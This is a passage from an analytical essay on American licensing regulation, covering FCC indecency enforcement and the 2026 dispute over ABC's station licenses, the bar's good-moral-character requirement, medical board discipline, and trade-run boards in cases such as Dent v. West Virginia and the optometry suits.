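In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC by five votes to four. Justice Stevens reasoned that broadcasts enter the home and that children can easily hear them. Protecting children gave the rule a purpose beyond enforcing good manners, but neither the FCC nor the justices required proof that the words had harmed anyone. For about 25 years, the FCC applied the rule cautiously and generally tolerated a single swear word.

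Complaints to the FCC then rose from fewer than 350 a year in 2000 and 2001 to about 14,000 in 2002 and about 240,000 in 2003. In December 2004 the trade magazine *Mediaweek* reported an FCC estimate that one campaign group, the Parents Television Council, had filed 99.8 percent of the 2003 complaints. The council sent its members alerts with forms they could submit online. Its members were entitled to complain, but because the council had organized them so well, the total did not measure how many viewers had taken offense on their own.

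In 2004 the FCC proposed a fine of about $1.2 million against Fox stations for an episode of the reality show *Married by America*, citing 159 complaints. When the journalist Jeff Jarvis asked to see the complaints, the FCC produced 90. They came from 23 people, and nearly all were copies of the same letter.

The FCC also tightened its indecency rule that year. The singer Bono had sworn during an awards broadcast on NBC, and FCC staff had found that the broadcast was not indecent. The commissioners overruled the staff and decided that even one fleeting use of the word could violate the law. More than 60 ABC stations then refused to show *Saving Private Ryan*, a film about World War II, on Veterans Day in 2004. The FCC later accepted the swearing in the film but penalized similar words in a documentary about blues musicians. In 2006 Congress raised the maximum fine tenfold, to $325,000 for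 each violation.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out several of the FCC's findings over remarks by two celebrities on Fox awards shows and roughly seven seconds of nudity in an ABC police drama. The justices held that the networks had not had fair notice, because all the broadcasts aired before the 2004 change. They did not decide whether the new policy violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Over the following months the FCC dismissed more than a million old complaints and said it would concentrate on egregious cases.

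The stricter enforcement after 2004 is a good example of moralism. The text of the law had not changed, and the FCC did not show that a stray swear word harmed children more than it had in the 1990s. Yandle's theory does not explain much here, because no business was clearly behind the campaign. Cable channels may have gained viewers because the indecency rule did not cover them, but there is little evidence that they encouraged the complaints.

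### News distortion and the Kimmel affair

The FCC's present dispute with ABC began with a different policy, the rule against news distortion. According to Duke Law's *Why the FCC is reviving the news distortion rule* (2025), an interview with the legal scholar Stuart Benjamin, the FCC must prove three things to find that a station broke this rule. The program must be a news program, the owners or managers must have taken part in a deliberate attempt to mislead on something significant, and there must be outside evidence, such as written instructions or a bribe. Since 1982 the FCC has found only one violation, and the penalty was a letter. In that case, the producers of a report on an "unsafe" truck had attached incendiary devices to the truck's gas tank.

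On January 16, 2025, four days before President Donald Trump returned to office, FCC staff rejected four complaints about coverage. Three came from the Center for American Rights, a conservative legal group led by Daniel Suhr, and were about how ABC, CBS and NBC had treated Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, in the 2024 campaign. The fourth came from the Media and Democracy Project, which opposed renewing the license of Fox's Philadelphia station, mainly because a voting machine company had accused Fox News of defamation.

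Two days after Brendan Carr became chairman on January 20, the FCC revived the three complaints against Fox's competitors. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Fox complaint stayed dismissed. One argument for treating it differently was that Fox News is a cable channel and does not need a broadcast license. But the FCC later asked an appeals court not to make it review the challenge to the Fox station at all, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*. It wanted to review ABC's stations years ahead of schedule.

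In September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel criticized how Trump and his supporters had reacted to the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Carr called the monologue a "concerted effort to lie to the American people". On a podcast on September 17, Carr said that companies could "take action on Kimmel" or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". ABC suspended the show within hours and restored it on September 22.

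Carr's remarks were probably not the only cause, since two large owners of ABC-affiliated stations had said they would stop carrying the show and many viewers were angry. One of those owners, Nexstar, needed the FCC's approval for a merger, so its pressure was not entirely independent of the government. Benjamin told Duke Law that it would be unprecedented to treat Kimmel's comedy show as a news program. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called Carr's threat "dangerous as hell".

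On March 14, 2026, Carr replied to a post by Trump complaining about coverage of the conflict with Iran. Carr wrote that stations broadcasting "fake news" could still correct course before their license renewals and would lose their licenses if they did not. The warning had limited force because none of ABC's eight stations was due for renewal before 2028.

### The early renewal order

On April 23, in a sketch about a Washington dinner for journalists, Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had "a glow like an expectant widow". A shooting took place at the dinner two days later. On April 27, the president said the joke was a call to violence and demanded that ABC fire Kimmel. The next day, the FCC ordered all eight stations to apply for renewal within 30 days.

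The FCC did not mention the joke in its two-page order. It wrote that it had been investigating the stations for unlawful discrimination, that Disney, ABC's parent company, had "purported to respond" to its questions, and that early applications would help the investigation. It cited a rule that lets it demand an application when doing so is "essential to the proper conduct" of an investigation. According to ABC, the FCC had not used the rule for more than half a century until the day before. The order brought the reviews forward by two and a half to five years.

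On May 28, the day ABC's applications were due, the FCC published a seven-page notice reminding all broadcasters of their duties. TV Tech's *FCC Reminds Broadcasters of Their Public Interest Obligations* reports that the FCC pointed out that the government could earn billions of dollars by auctioning frequencies that stations use for free, and listed news distortion among the possible grounds for losing a license. Media Confidential's *FCC Issues 'Reminder' To Broadcasters* (2026) notes that the FCC also promised to apply the standard to sales of stations.

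Six petitions against renewal followed, including ones from two conservative groups, the Center for American Rights and the Media Research Center. More than 150,000 people sent short comments, most of them supporting ABC. ABC's stations had run commercials with a code that took viewers to the FCC's website, so these comments are about as poor a measure of public opinion as the form letters of 2003.

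On July 16, ABC chose not to broadcast a speech by President Trump live on its main network. Trump said in the speech that ABC and NBC should lose their licenses over the decision, and Carr said the FCC would consider it in the renewal review. This is hard to reconcile with the review's stated reason, because whether a network carries a speech has nothing to do with whom it hires.

ABC and Disney sued on August 18. They argued that the FCC was punishing them for their speech and that it could not grant the applications yet, because the law does not allow renewal more than 30 days before a license expires. The early review could therefore end only in a refusal or a long wait.

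### The defense from precedent

Carr argues that broadcasters accept duties that newspapers do not. In a television interview reported in DailyFoxNews' *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC* (2026), he said that broadcasters should stand "in the shoes of the entire community that they serve". The Federal Radio Commission said much the same in 1929 about its "well-rounded program". The complaints by Suhr's group also rest on the idea that a license holder owes its audience a fair account of both sides.

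The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026) quotes *Red Lion* and the 1943 network case for the principle that nobody has a constitutional right to a broadcast license. It also cites decisions that a station that intentionally discriminates in employment does not serve the public interest, including one in a case brought by a branch of the NAACP. The FCC now applies those discrimination rulings to corporate diversity programs, which it suspects of favoring some employees by race or sex.

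Earlier chairmen also threatened not to renew licenses. CEI recalls that in 1961 Newton Minow, a Kennedy appointee, called television a "vast wasteland" and told station owners that there was "nothing permanent or sacred about a broadcast license". Minow was complaining about quality rather than political opinions, but he was still using his licensing power to impose his taste. CEI rightly concludes that past misuse does not excuse misuse now, though the examples count against treating Carr as a complete break with the past.

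Precedent supports the powers to review licenses and investigate discrimination, but it gives much less support to using them to punish a joke. Even Frankfurter's 1943 opinion ruled out favoring applicants for their political views, and the ban on censorship is still in force. Inserra adds that the argument from scarce frequencies is much weaker now that viewers also have cable and the internet.

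Former FCC chairs, commissioners and senior officials from both parties opposed the petitions in Goodman, Lopez and colleagues (2026), *Opposition of Former Chairs, Commissioners, Chiefs of Staff, General Counsels*. ABC quotes their description of the early review as "an assault on free speech disguised as regulatory process". Their agreement carries some weight because many of them once held the same powers and would have had reason to defend them.

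ABC had to show in court that the FCC would not have issued the order if it had not wanted to punish ABC's speech. The FCC's strongest reply was that it had been investigating Disney for more than a year and that Disney's answers of April 21 were inadequate, which would explain an order a week later. But FCC staff did not send Disney their eleven-page account of what was wrong with those answers until May 15. ABC says that by August it had responded to more than 600 requests and handed over more than 13,000 pages in this investigation and another one.

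On November 25, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the review and refused to dismiss the suit. She wrote that "this is not a close case" (Commander, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, 2026). She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licenses, and found that Carr had taken his words as "marching orders" (NPR, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*, 2026).

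AliKhan, appointed by President Biden, found that ABC was likely to win but did not issue a final judgment. She rejected the FCC's argument that only an appeals court could hear the case, a question that may well decide any appeal. Two days later, Carr said that she had "got the facts and the law wrong" and that the FCC had other remedies to pursue.

The evidence for political use is unusually strong. The FCC has treated ABC differently from Fox, and the president and the FCC chairman have both publicly linked the licenses to programs. In most of the earlier cases, historians had to infer political motives or wait for the release of tapes and memoirs. Investigating discrimination is still a proper purpose, and the FCC may yet find some.

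### Pressure without revocation

The FCC almost never takes a license away. Benjamin counts only a handful of revocations and refusals in the past 25 years, all for serious breaches of objective rules, such as lying to the FCC about a fraud conviction. ABC's stations keep broadcasting during the review and any appeal. The FCC argued that a company as rich as ABC could easily bear an investigation and that any effect on its programs was self-inflicted.

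A station that gives time to one candidate normally has to offer equal time to rivals, but Congress exempted genuine news interviews. According to ABC, the FCC ruled in 2002 that the network's talk show *The View* qualified for the exemption. In February 2026 the show interviewed James Talarico, the Texas Democrat who later beat Ken Paxton in the Senate race. ABC says the FCC asked its Houston station about the interview nine days later, and in July demanded the staff's internal messages about candidates and a list of the staff's political donations over four years.

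No candidate appeared on *The View* between that first inquiry and the August lawsuit, and ABC says the pressure led it to pass over several. ABC had an interest in showing such effects, but the absence of candidates is easy to verify. Carr saw no need to enforce the equal time rule against talk radio, where conservative hosts have a strong presence. CBS kept a Talarico interview off the air because of the rule, but its late-night host Stephen Colbert put it on YouTube, where it drew 5.3 million views in less than 48 hours, about twice his usual television audience.

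An unresolved complaint can also put pressure on a broadcaster. The revived complaint against ABC's Philadelphia station was still pending in August 2026, more than a year and a half after staff had rejected it. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, had predicted the delay because, she said, "the process is the punishment". During the indecency campaign, pending complaints also held up license renewals for many stations, and some owners settled to clear the complaints.

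Merger review gives the FCC more leverage, because a company can lose a deal through delay alone and so can hardly spend two years proving that the FCC's conditions are unlawful. The FCC revived a complaint over CBS's editing of an interview with Harris while Skydance, a film company, was seeking approval to buy CBS's parent, Paramount. Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the interview, and no court decided whether CBS had done anything wrong. Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS News.

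Democrats have used such leverage as well. When Comcast tried to buy NBC Universal in 2010 and 2011, the FCC under a Democratic chairman obtained promises about Spanish-language programs, local news and internet access, though these conditions were public and did not concern political bias. In 2004 Democratic lawmakers and some commissioners wanted the FCC to investigate Sinclair, a station owner that planned to show a film attacking John Kerry, the party's presidential candidate. The Republican chairman, Michael Powell, refused to block the film. Sinclair still decided not to show all of it, but advertisers and shareholders had been complaining too.

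Legal costs fall hardest on small broadcasters. Disney had $94 billion in revenue in its 2025 financial year and could pay lawyers to answer hundreds of requests, but a local station might cancel a program after receiving one. The FCC began investigating KCBS, a San Francisco radio station, for reporting that immigration agents were in the area. The station then demoted a popular anchor and cut back its political programs, according to an Associated Press report that ABC cites.

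## Good moral character as a condition for professional licenses

Every American state requires proof of "good moral character" before it admits anyone to the bar, the licensed legal profession. A law graduate whose character is in doubt cannot practice until the examiners are satisfied, whereas ABC's stations can keep broadcasting while the FCC reviews their licenses.

### How a bar applicant proves good character

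Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about schools, jobs, debts, mental health and any trouble with the law. Swisher (2008), in *The Troubling Rise of the Legal Profession's Good Moral Character*, quotes an Iowa form that asked about every arrest, citation and charge, so applicants had to disclose even cases that had ended without a conviction. Examiners compare the answers with information from law schools and other sources. In 2003 each of the top twenty law schools also asked its own applicants about criminal conduct, and a student who gave the school and the bar different answers had to explain the discrepancy as well as the conduct.

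If doubts remain, the applicant must attend a hearing. In *The Folly of Expecting Evil*, Levin (2014) describes the process as slow, costly and sometimes embarrassing, since applicants may have to tell an employer why their admission is late. The state's highest court usually makes the final decision.

The applicant carries the burden of proof throughout, as radio stations did when they applied for renewal in 1928. Since nobody can prove a virtue, good character in practice means the absence of proven misconduct. The list of relevant conduct published by the National Conference of Bar Examiners, founded in 1931 to raise admission standards, includes crimes, false statements and cheating at school, but also "neglect of financial responsibilities" and "evidence of mental or emotional instability". Examiners can also refuse an applicant just for not answering their questions.

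Defenders of the requirement want to keep dishonest people away from clients. Lawyers hold other people's money and learn their secrets, and a client may not discover a theft until the money is gone and revoking the lawyer's license won't bring it back. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1957 that a profession with such duties had to demand "truth-speaking" and "a high sense of honor". Levin notes a less generous explanation, that the inquiry protects the profession's reputation and, with it, its monopoly on legal work.

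### Women, immigrants and Jews

The requirement began as a test of honesty. In 1707 the governor of Maryland ordered an examination of would-be lawyers' "honesty and good behaviour", and in the 1740s Virginia required applicants to have a court certify their honesty. But officials seldom turned anyone away over character, and Swisher found virtually no reported case of it in the nineteenth century.

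States openly barred women from professions, so they did not need a character test to keep them out. In 1873, the US Supreme Court let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a law license, though nobody had accused her of dishonesty. Justice Joseph Bradley thought that the "natural and proper timidity and delicacy" of women made them unfit for many occupations. He presented this as a fact about women's character, which shows how easily a judge could mistake custom for evidence of unfitness.

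Character screening became a serious obstacle in the 1920s, when many sons of immigrants were entering the legal profession. By 1927 most states had added interviews, questionnaires or special committees. At a 1933 conference of bar examiners, a former chairman of the American Bar Association's section on legal education said, apparently meaning to be generous, that an applicant might show wonderful character even though "his parents were born in Russia".

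Pennsylvania had the best-known system of character review. From 1928 a student needed a practicing lawyer as a sponsor and had to appear before a county board before starting law school and again before admission to the bar. Jewish admissions to the bar fell afterwards, and by later accounts the state admitted no Black lawyers between 1933 and 1943. These figures do not isolate the effect of the character interviews, because the Depression made law school harder to afford and applicants also had to pass an examination. But the early interview could discourage students who would not show up in counts of refusals, and students without family connections had more trouble finding a sponsor.

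This is a fairly pure case of drift. A test of honesty that had hardly been used for a century became a way to exclude people by birth, and the examiners did not show that the people they excluded were less honest. Established lawyers also gained from having fewer competitors during the Depression, so the change was partly prejudice and partly capture.

### Suspected communists

After the Second World War, bar examiners began to consider applicants' politics. In New Mexico, they refused to let Rudolph Schware take the bar examination. Schware had belonged to the Communist Party from 1932 to 1940. He had used false names in the 1930s, partly to get jobs from employers who would not hire Jews, and police had arrested him several times, though none of the arrests led to a conviction. He had since served in the army and gone to law school in New Mexico.

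In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the US Supreme Court ruled for Schware without dissent. It held that a state may require good character, but that its requirements must have a rational connection with fitness to practice law. The Court found that Schware's membership in the Communist Party, which had ended more than a decade earlier, and his arrests, which had all ended without a conviction, did not show that he was unfit in the 1950s.

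On the same day, the justices ruled for Raphael Konigsberg, a California applicant who had refused to tell the examiners whether he was a Communist. Forty-two people had vouched for him. Justice Hugo Black, writing for a divided court, found no good reason in the evidence to doubt Konigsberg's character. He also wrote that the good-character requirement was vague enough to be "easily adapted to fit personal views and predilections".

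California gave Konigsberg another hearing, and he again refused to answer. This time the examiners rejected him for obstructing their investigation. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the rejection five to four, although the state had still not proved his bad character. It also upheld the exclusion of George Anastaplo, an Illinois applicant, even though nobody had produced evidence that he was a Communist. Anastaplo had cited the Declaration of Independence for the right to overthrow a tyrannical government and had then refused, on principle, to discuss his political associations.

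Schware won in 1957 because he had answered the state's questions, so the state had only his past to use against him. Konigsberg and Anastaplo lost in 1961 because they had to prove their fitness, so the state could treat a refusal to answer as a failure of proof. The 1961 decisions therefore removed much of the protection that the 1957 decisions had seemed to give, because a state that could not lawfully reject an applicant for his opinions could ask about them and reject him for not answering.

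Bar examiners asked about Communist membership because they believed that Communists favored violent revolution, which would conflict with a lawyer's oath to support the Constitution. But they did not show that Konigsberg or Anastaplo had planned any violence or would have mistreated a client, and they would hardly have demanded the same assurances from a Republican. Excluding the two men was therefore a political use of the character requirement. In 1971 the Supreme Court still let New York ask some questions about membership in revolutionary groups, but it struck down broader questions in Arizona and Ohio.

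State judges sometimes overturned the examiners' rejections. In 1966 California's highest court ordered the examiners to admit Terence Hallinan, later San Francisco's elected district attorney, to the bar. They had rejected him over several fistfights and his arrests at civil rights sit-ins.

### Sex and debt

The Florida Supreme Court disbarred Harris Kimball in 1957 after police arrested him with another man on a beach. In *Florida Bar v. Kay* (1970), it disciplined another lawyer for a homosexual act in a public restroom. One justice, writing separately, thought the state should first have to show a substantial connection between private conduct and the public's welfare. The court moved closer to that view in 1978, when it ruled that a bar applicant's attraction to men did not in itself make him unfit.

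Kimball, meanwhile, had moved to New York and applied to the bar there. New York's highest court cleared the way for his admission in 1973, even though Florida had found him unfit on the same history and sex between men was still a crime in New York. Because the conduct in both Florida cases took place in public, the state had some reason to enforce its laws on public conduct, but a criminal court could do so with a fine. Neither episode suggested that the lawyer had cheated or neglected a client, so taking away his license for it was moralism.

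A Virginia judge refused to certify Bonnie Cord's good character because she lived with a man she had not married. The Virginia Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1979, holding that her living arrangements had no bearing on her fitness to practice law.

Applicants who had gone bankrupt present a harder problem, since lawyers manage clients' money. In 1978 the Florida Supreme Court rejected a graduate who had used bankruptcy to escape his student loans just as he was finishing law school. The same year it admitted another graduate who had also gone bankrupt but had children to support and no job. The distinction was reasonable as a judgment about responsibility, but both had used a remedy that federal law offered to everyone, and the first had not lied to or stolen from his creditors.

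### Rhode's study of the examiners

The legal scholar Deborah Rhode's *Moral Character as a Professional Credential*, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1985, was the first large study of how examiners used this discretion. Rhode questioned bar officials across the country and reviewed application forms and published court decisions. The forms and the officials' answers showed what examiners looked for in routine cases, which rarely reach a court.

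Examiners refused only about 0.2 percent of applicants in the early 1980s. Rhode argued that the process delayed or discouraged more people than it rejected, though nobody had counted them. She thought its most important effects might be to deter some people from applying and to make the profession look trustworthy.

Rhode also found that examiners disagreed sharply about what counted as bad character. One local committee in Michigan declined to certify an applicant who had broken a fishing license law ten years earlier. Around the same time, the state's central board admitted people convicted of child molesting and of conspiring to bomb a public building. Some examiners took marijuana convictions seriously, and others ignored them.

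Part of this disagreement may have been legitimate, because examiners are supposed to consider a person's whole history, and someone convicted of a serious crime may have spent many years proving that he had changed. It is harder to see how an old fishing violation could be relevant to legal practice. The contrast shows that an applicant's chances depended on which examiners read the file, though it does not prove bias against any particular group.

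A review of published opinions found record numbers of reported cases about applicants with criminal records and of reported refusals, although Swisher had expected to find that screening had become more lenient since Rhode's study. These counts do not show that the average applicant faced a greater risk, because they cover only disputes that produced a published opinion and the number of applicants had also changed. Levin's later figures suggest that refusals remained rare. Connecticut turned down one or two people a year, about 0.14 percent, and the rate in other states for which Levin gives percentages was between 0.18 and 1 percent.

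A low refusal rate could mean that examiners are restrained, or that people with a troubled past decide against spending three years and a lot of money on law school because a committee may reject them at the end. Levin points out that deterring these people could protect the public, if they would have become bad lawyers, or deprive it of some good ones.

### Whether the past predicts misconduct

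The case for examining every applicant's past depends on whether it helps identify lawyers who will later harm clients. For most of the requirement's history, nobody tested whether it did. A 1992 Minnesota study suggested a link between some earlier conduct and later discipline, but its design was weak. Informal tracking in Michigan found no link.

Leslie Levin, Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman ran a much more careful test in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015). They compared the information that 1,343 applicants had given the Connecticut bar with the applicants' later disciplinary records. According to an earlier report on the project, LSAC's *Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, the lawyers joined the bar between 1989 and 1992, which left many years for misconduct to come to light.

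Some of the information was associated with a higher risk of discipline, but it had extremely little predictive power. Suppose, for example, that 2 percent of all lawyers will face discipline and that some warning sign doubles the risk to 4 percent. If examiners refused 100 applicants with that sign, they would keep out four people who would later have been disciplined and 96 who would not. *Rethinking the Character and Fitness Inquiry* (Levin 2014) concludes that examiners would be very unlikely to refuse anyone over increases in risk as slight as those in the Connecticut data.

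Several of the warning signs were also more closely linked to mild discipline than to severe discipline, whereas one would expect the reverse if they revealed deep dishonesty. The three researchers suggested that an applicant's history may affect the kind of career he has. For example, someone with poor grades and heavy debts may end up practicing alone, with little help and clients who are more likely to complain. Levin adds that psychologists and sociologists have found that workplaces strongly affect whether people behave ethically, and the examiners cannot observe a workplace the applicant has not yet joined.

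The Connecticut study could follow only people whom the bar had admitted, so it could not show what the rejected applicants would have done. They may have been much more dangerous than anyone in the sample. Discipline is also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since many clients never complain. These limits make the study weak evidence about whether to admit someone who has repeatedly stolen from an employer, but it is still strong evidence against treating ordinary debts or minor offenses as signs of a bad lawyer.

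For such extreme cases, examiners still have to use judgment. In 2014 the California Supreme Court unanimously refused to admit Stephen Glass to the bar. Glass, a former journalist, had invented material for more than forty magazine articles in the 1990s. Two levels of California's State Bar Court had found him fit, so reasonable people could disagree about whether he had changed. But he had deceived employers and readers for years in a job that depended on telling the truth, and when he later applied to the New York bar, he was less than frank, giving examiners an incomplete list of his fabrications. The decision was cautious and closely tied to the harm the requirement is meant to prevent.

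### Doctors' character and doctors' competence

Many states also require good moral character of doctors, and medical boards can discipline them later for "unprofessional conduct". In *Character, Competence, and the Principles of Medical Discipline*, Sawicki (2010) argues that the boards spend too much effort on doctors' private failings and too little on poor medical care. In the Federation of State Medical Boards data she used, only 14.2 percent of disciplinary actions from 1999 to 2008 clearly concerned clinical competence. Other researchers using different records put the share at 18.8 percent or as high as a third.

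One medical board director told federal investigators in the 1980s that his board had never disciplined anyone for malpractice and that in malpractice cases "we tend to look for another basis". Boards have punished doctors for tax fraud, shoplifting and drunk driving. A Nevada board disciplined a chiropractor convicted of involuntary manslaughter after he shoved a man at a car wash. A study of board actions over criminal conduct in the 1990s found that nearly a quarter involved neither patients nor the health system.

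The data do not show that boards care more about character than about competence. In Sawicki's figures, criminal convictions accounted for only 4.7 percent of actions, a third of the share for competence. Another 14.1 percent were for unspecified unprofessional or unethical conduct, which could have included poor care, and boards recorded no usable reason in about a quarter of cases. The evidence on severity is mixed. Boards tended to impose heavier penalties for some broad categories of crime unrelated to medicine, but when researchers compared individual offenses, those involving patients generally drew more severe orders.

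It does seem clear that boards rarely act on poor care, the danger patients most need protection from. Cost probably explains part of this. When a professional has a criminal conviction, a court has already established the offense, whereas proving incompetence can require expert witnesses and months of argument over medical records. A board with a small budget can therefore look active by pursuing the easier cases, even if it does not intend to police anyone's morals.

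Sawicki's main example is an Ohio doctor named Ansar, who treated patients at a veterans' hospital. During a bitter divorce, he cut himself and told officers that his wife had attacked him with a knife. He withdrew the story when he realized the police were about to take her into custody. A court convicted him of filing a false report, and the medical board suspended his license for six months because the crime involved "moral turpitude", a legal term for serious immorality. Sawicki argues that the criminal court had already dealt with the offense and that the suspension did more to deprive veterans of a doctor than to protect them.

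She is probably right about the veterans, but the case involves more than moralism. Ansar told a lie that could have sent an innocent person to jail, and patients rely on doctors to keep honest records. A California court made a similar argument in 1980, when it upheld discipline for tax fraud because it was hard to "compartmentalize dishonesty". The argument has some force for fraud and false reports, but much less for possessing marijuana for personal use. A board disciplined a California doctor for that, and in 1974 an appeals court told the board to dismiss the case.

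Courts rarely intervene in this way. The rational connection that *Schware* required is easy to show, because a judge can link almost any fault to a doctor's work. In 2008, for example, another California court reasoned that a doctor who shoplifted might be distracted from seriously ill patients. Sawicki therefore wants boards to apply a stricter test than judges require of them and to start with the misconduct most closely connected to patient care.

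### Old convictions

The requirement now reaches far beyond law and medicine. Rhode's *Virtue and the Law* (2018) estimates that licensing laws cover almost a third of American workers and typically require proof of good character. Federal household surveys find that fewer workers, a little over a fifth, hold a license. By either count, the requirement affects tens of millions of jobs, and about 70 million Americans have a criminal record. Earlier lists of licensed occupations with a character test included barbers, piano tuners and, as Swisher notes, sellers of erotica.

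The main dispute today is how long a conviction should count. In September 2025, Connecticut's statewide grievance committee found that a lawyer convicted ten years earlier of filing false federal tax returns lacked the moral character to return to practice (DeRosa, 2025, *Convicted Atty Lacks Moral Fitness, Ethics Panel Says*). The offense was old but not minor, and it involved lying on a financial document of a kind lawyers often prepare for other people.

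Connecticut's courts had been similarly strict with Joseph Ganim, who was convicted of sixteen federal felonies for things he did as mayor of Bridgeport. After he left prison, a local committee found him fit to practice law again, but in 2014 the state's supreme court held that the committee had abused its discretion (Justia, *State Grievance Comm. v. Ganim*). Bridgeport's voters elected him mayor again in 2015. Both refusals look like reasonable caution because the lawyers had already abused positions of trust or lied for gain, though a fixed waiting period would have made it clearer what they had to do.

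Caution is harder to defend when the crime was long ago and unrelated to the work. In 2009 the criminologists Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura used New York records to measure how long a person with one arrest had to go without another before he was no more likely to be arrested than others his age. It took about four years for an 18-year-old arrested for burglary and about eight for one arrested for robbery. The study measured arrests, not professional misconduct, but a board that rejects an applicant over a burglary from twenty years ago needs a reason other than the risk that he will commit another.

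Courtney Haveman and Amanda Spillane wanted to work in Pennsylvania as estheticians, who give facials and other skin treatments. The state's cosmetology board denied both women licenses, saying their past offenses connected with addiction showed a lack of good moral character. They sued, and in 2020 a Pennsylvania court struck down the character requirement for cosmetologists, partly because the state had no such requirement for barbers.

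## Licensing boards run by the trades they license

In 1882 West Virginia's board of health refused to certify a doctor named Dent, who had practiced in Newburg since 1876. A new state law let doctors continue only if they had practiced in the state for ten years before March 1881, passed an examination, or held a diploma from a "reputable" medical college. Dent had not practiced long enough, so he offered a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati. Eclectic doctors relied heavily on plant remedies, and the mainstream profession looked down on them. The board rejected the diploma because the college did not meet its definition of "reputable." Dent went on practicing, and a court fined him $50.

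In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Justice Field reasoned that anyone may need a doctor but "comparatively few can judge" a doctor's learning and skill, so patients must rely on the license. A state could therefore set qualifications as strict as it liked, provided they suited the profession and people could meet them through reasonable study.

This is still the best argument for licensing. It did not depend on evidence that Dent was a bad doctor. The agreed facts contained no such evidence, but they also contained no mention of him trying the examination. Field assumed that the body issuing licenses would be competent to judge, and he did not ask whether it would be impartial. The state medical society, which represented mainstream doctors, had campaigned for the law, which let the board decide which rival colleges were "reputable". According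 to the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, which describes historian James Mohr's book on the case, the ruling gave constitutional approval to "the conscious formation of a new profession".

States staffed licensing boards with practitioners from the start, as Justice Samuel Alito described in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). In 1893, for example, Washington State gave the licensing of dentists to five practicing dentists. The choice made sense because examining dentists requires a dentist's training.

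Having the trades run their own licensing boards also gave the examiners a stake in the result. Suppose a board of dentists considers a requirement that would keep two newcomers out of a town. This protects patients if the newcomers are dangerous, but if they are competent and just charge less, it only keeps prices up. The town's existing dentists gain either way, so the board's support is weak evidence that patients need the requirement. Even the board members may not be able to tell whether it protects patients or only limits competition.

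### Eyeglasses

Optometrists test eyesight and prescribe lenses, while opticians grind the lenses and fit the frames. By the 1930s, chains of optical shops were hiring optometrists and using cheap eye tests to sell glasses. State officials sued to stop them, often through quo warranto actions.

In *Corporation Leasing Department in Its Store to Licensed Optometrist* (1931), the Ohio attorney general concluded that a store was practicing optometry if it leased space to an optometrist and advertised the department as its own. The Buhl Optical Company, which had shops in several Ohio cities, employed optometrists as managers until April 1935, then began leasing them offices instead. The lease capped the price of an eye test at one dollar, which the optometrist kept, and required him to send patients who needed glasses to Buhl.

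Ohio sued to expel the Buhl Optical Company from the state. In *State Ex Rel. Bricker v. Buhl Optical Co* (1936), the Ohio Supreme Court reasoned that an optometrist needs some understanding of the human body, so a company could not sell his services as it might sell a licensed plumber's. The judges worried that a company could pay an optometrist so well that he could afford to test eyes for free or for a nominal fee, which would make his office "a mere adjunct of the optical business". The opinion does not mention a patient who got the wrong glasses. The court let Buhl stay in Ohio but barred it from practicing optometry, controlling an optometrist's prices or keeping his records.

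The Oregon Supreme Court gave fuller health reasons in *State Ex Rel. Sisemore v. Standard Optical Co* (1947), which reversed a trial judge's ruling for the company. Standard Optical had shops in Eugene and Klamath Falls, where salaried optometrists tested eyes for free, whether or not the customer bought anything. The justices pointed out that an optometrist has to recognize signs of disease and send the patient to a doctor, and that missing those signs could lead to blindness. They also feared that an optometrist employed by a seller of glasses would prescribe glasses that people did not need.

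That is a real conflict of interest, but an independent optometrist who sells glasses has it too. The judges cited no patient whom the company's optometrists had misled or failed to refer. The company's general manager had testified that its optometrists had to follow a price list because "it has been the practice of optometry to charge all the traffic would bear". He seems to have been criticizing other optometrists, but the judges treated the remark as a description of the company's own prices. Meanwhile, Oregon's optometry law classed advertisements that used phrases like "lowest prices in town" as unprofessional conduct, in the same clause as deceptive advertisements.

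The court barred the company from practicing optometry but did not dissolve it. Hall presents the Ohio and Oregon rulings as examples of judges fitting the remedy to the offense. That is a fair description of the penalty, but the ban still ended the free eye tests.

Courts elsewhere disagreed about whether the law required this. In *Attorney General v. Kindy*, Michigan's attorney general lost a similar suit against an optical company, and the Oregon judges acknowledged that Georgia, Minnesota, New Jersey and Maryland allowed such employment. The state did not always sue on its own initiative. In Missouri, *State ex rel. Schneider's Credit Jewelers v. Brackman* arose from a quo warranto suit that a county prosecutor filed against a jewelry company on behalf of the members of the state optometry board and four other optometrists.

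In 1953 Oklahoma's legislature went further and prohibited opticians from fitting or duplicating lenses without a prescription from an optometrist or an eye doctor. It also banned advertising for frames and kept eye examiners out of retail stores. Lee Optical sued. The company belonged to the Texas owner of a national chain, according to the Institute for Justice's *Williamson v. Lee Optical*.

In *Lee Optical of Oklahoma v. Williamson* (1954), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma found that an optician could measure an old lens, or even a fragment of one, with a device called a lensometer. A witness testified that any reasonably intelligent person could learn to use it within several hours. Prescriptions almost never contained instructions for fitting the frames, and the evidence indicated that badly fitted glasses could not permanently injure the eye. The law also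 exempted ready-made glasses, whose buyers might never have had an eye examination. The court concluded that the law took a substantial and profitable part of the opticians' business without protecting anyone's sight, and it struck down several provisions.

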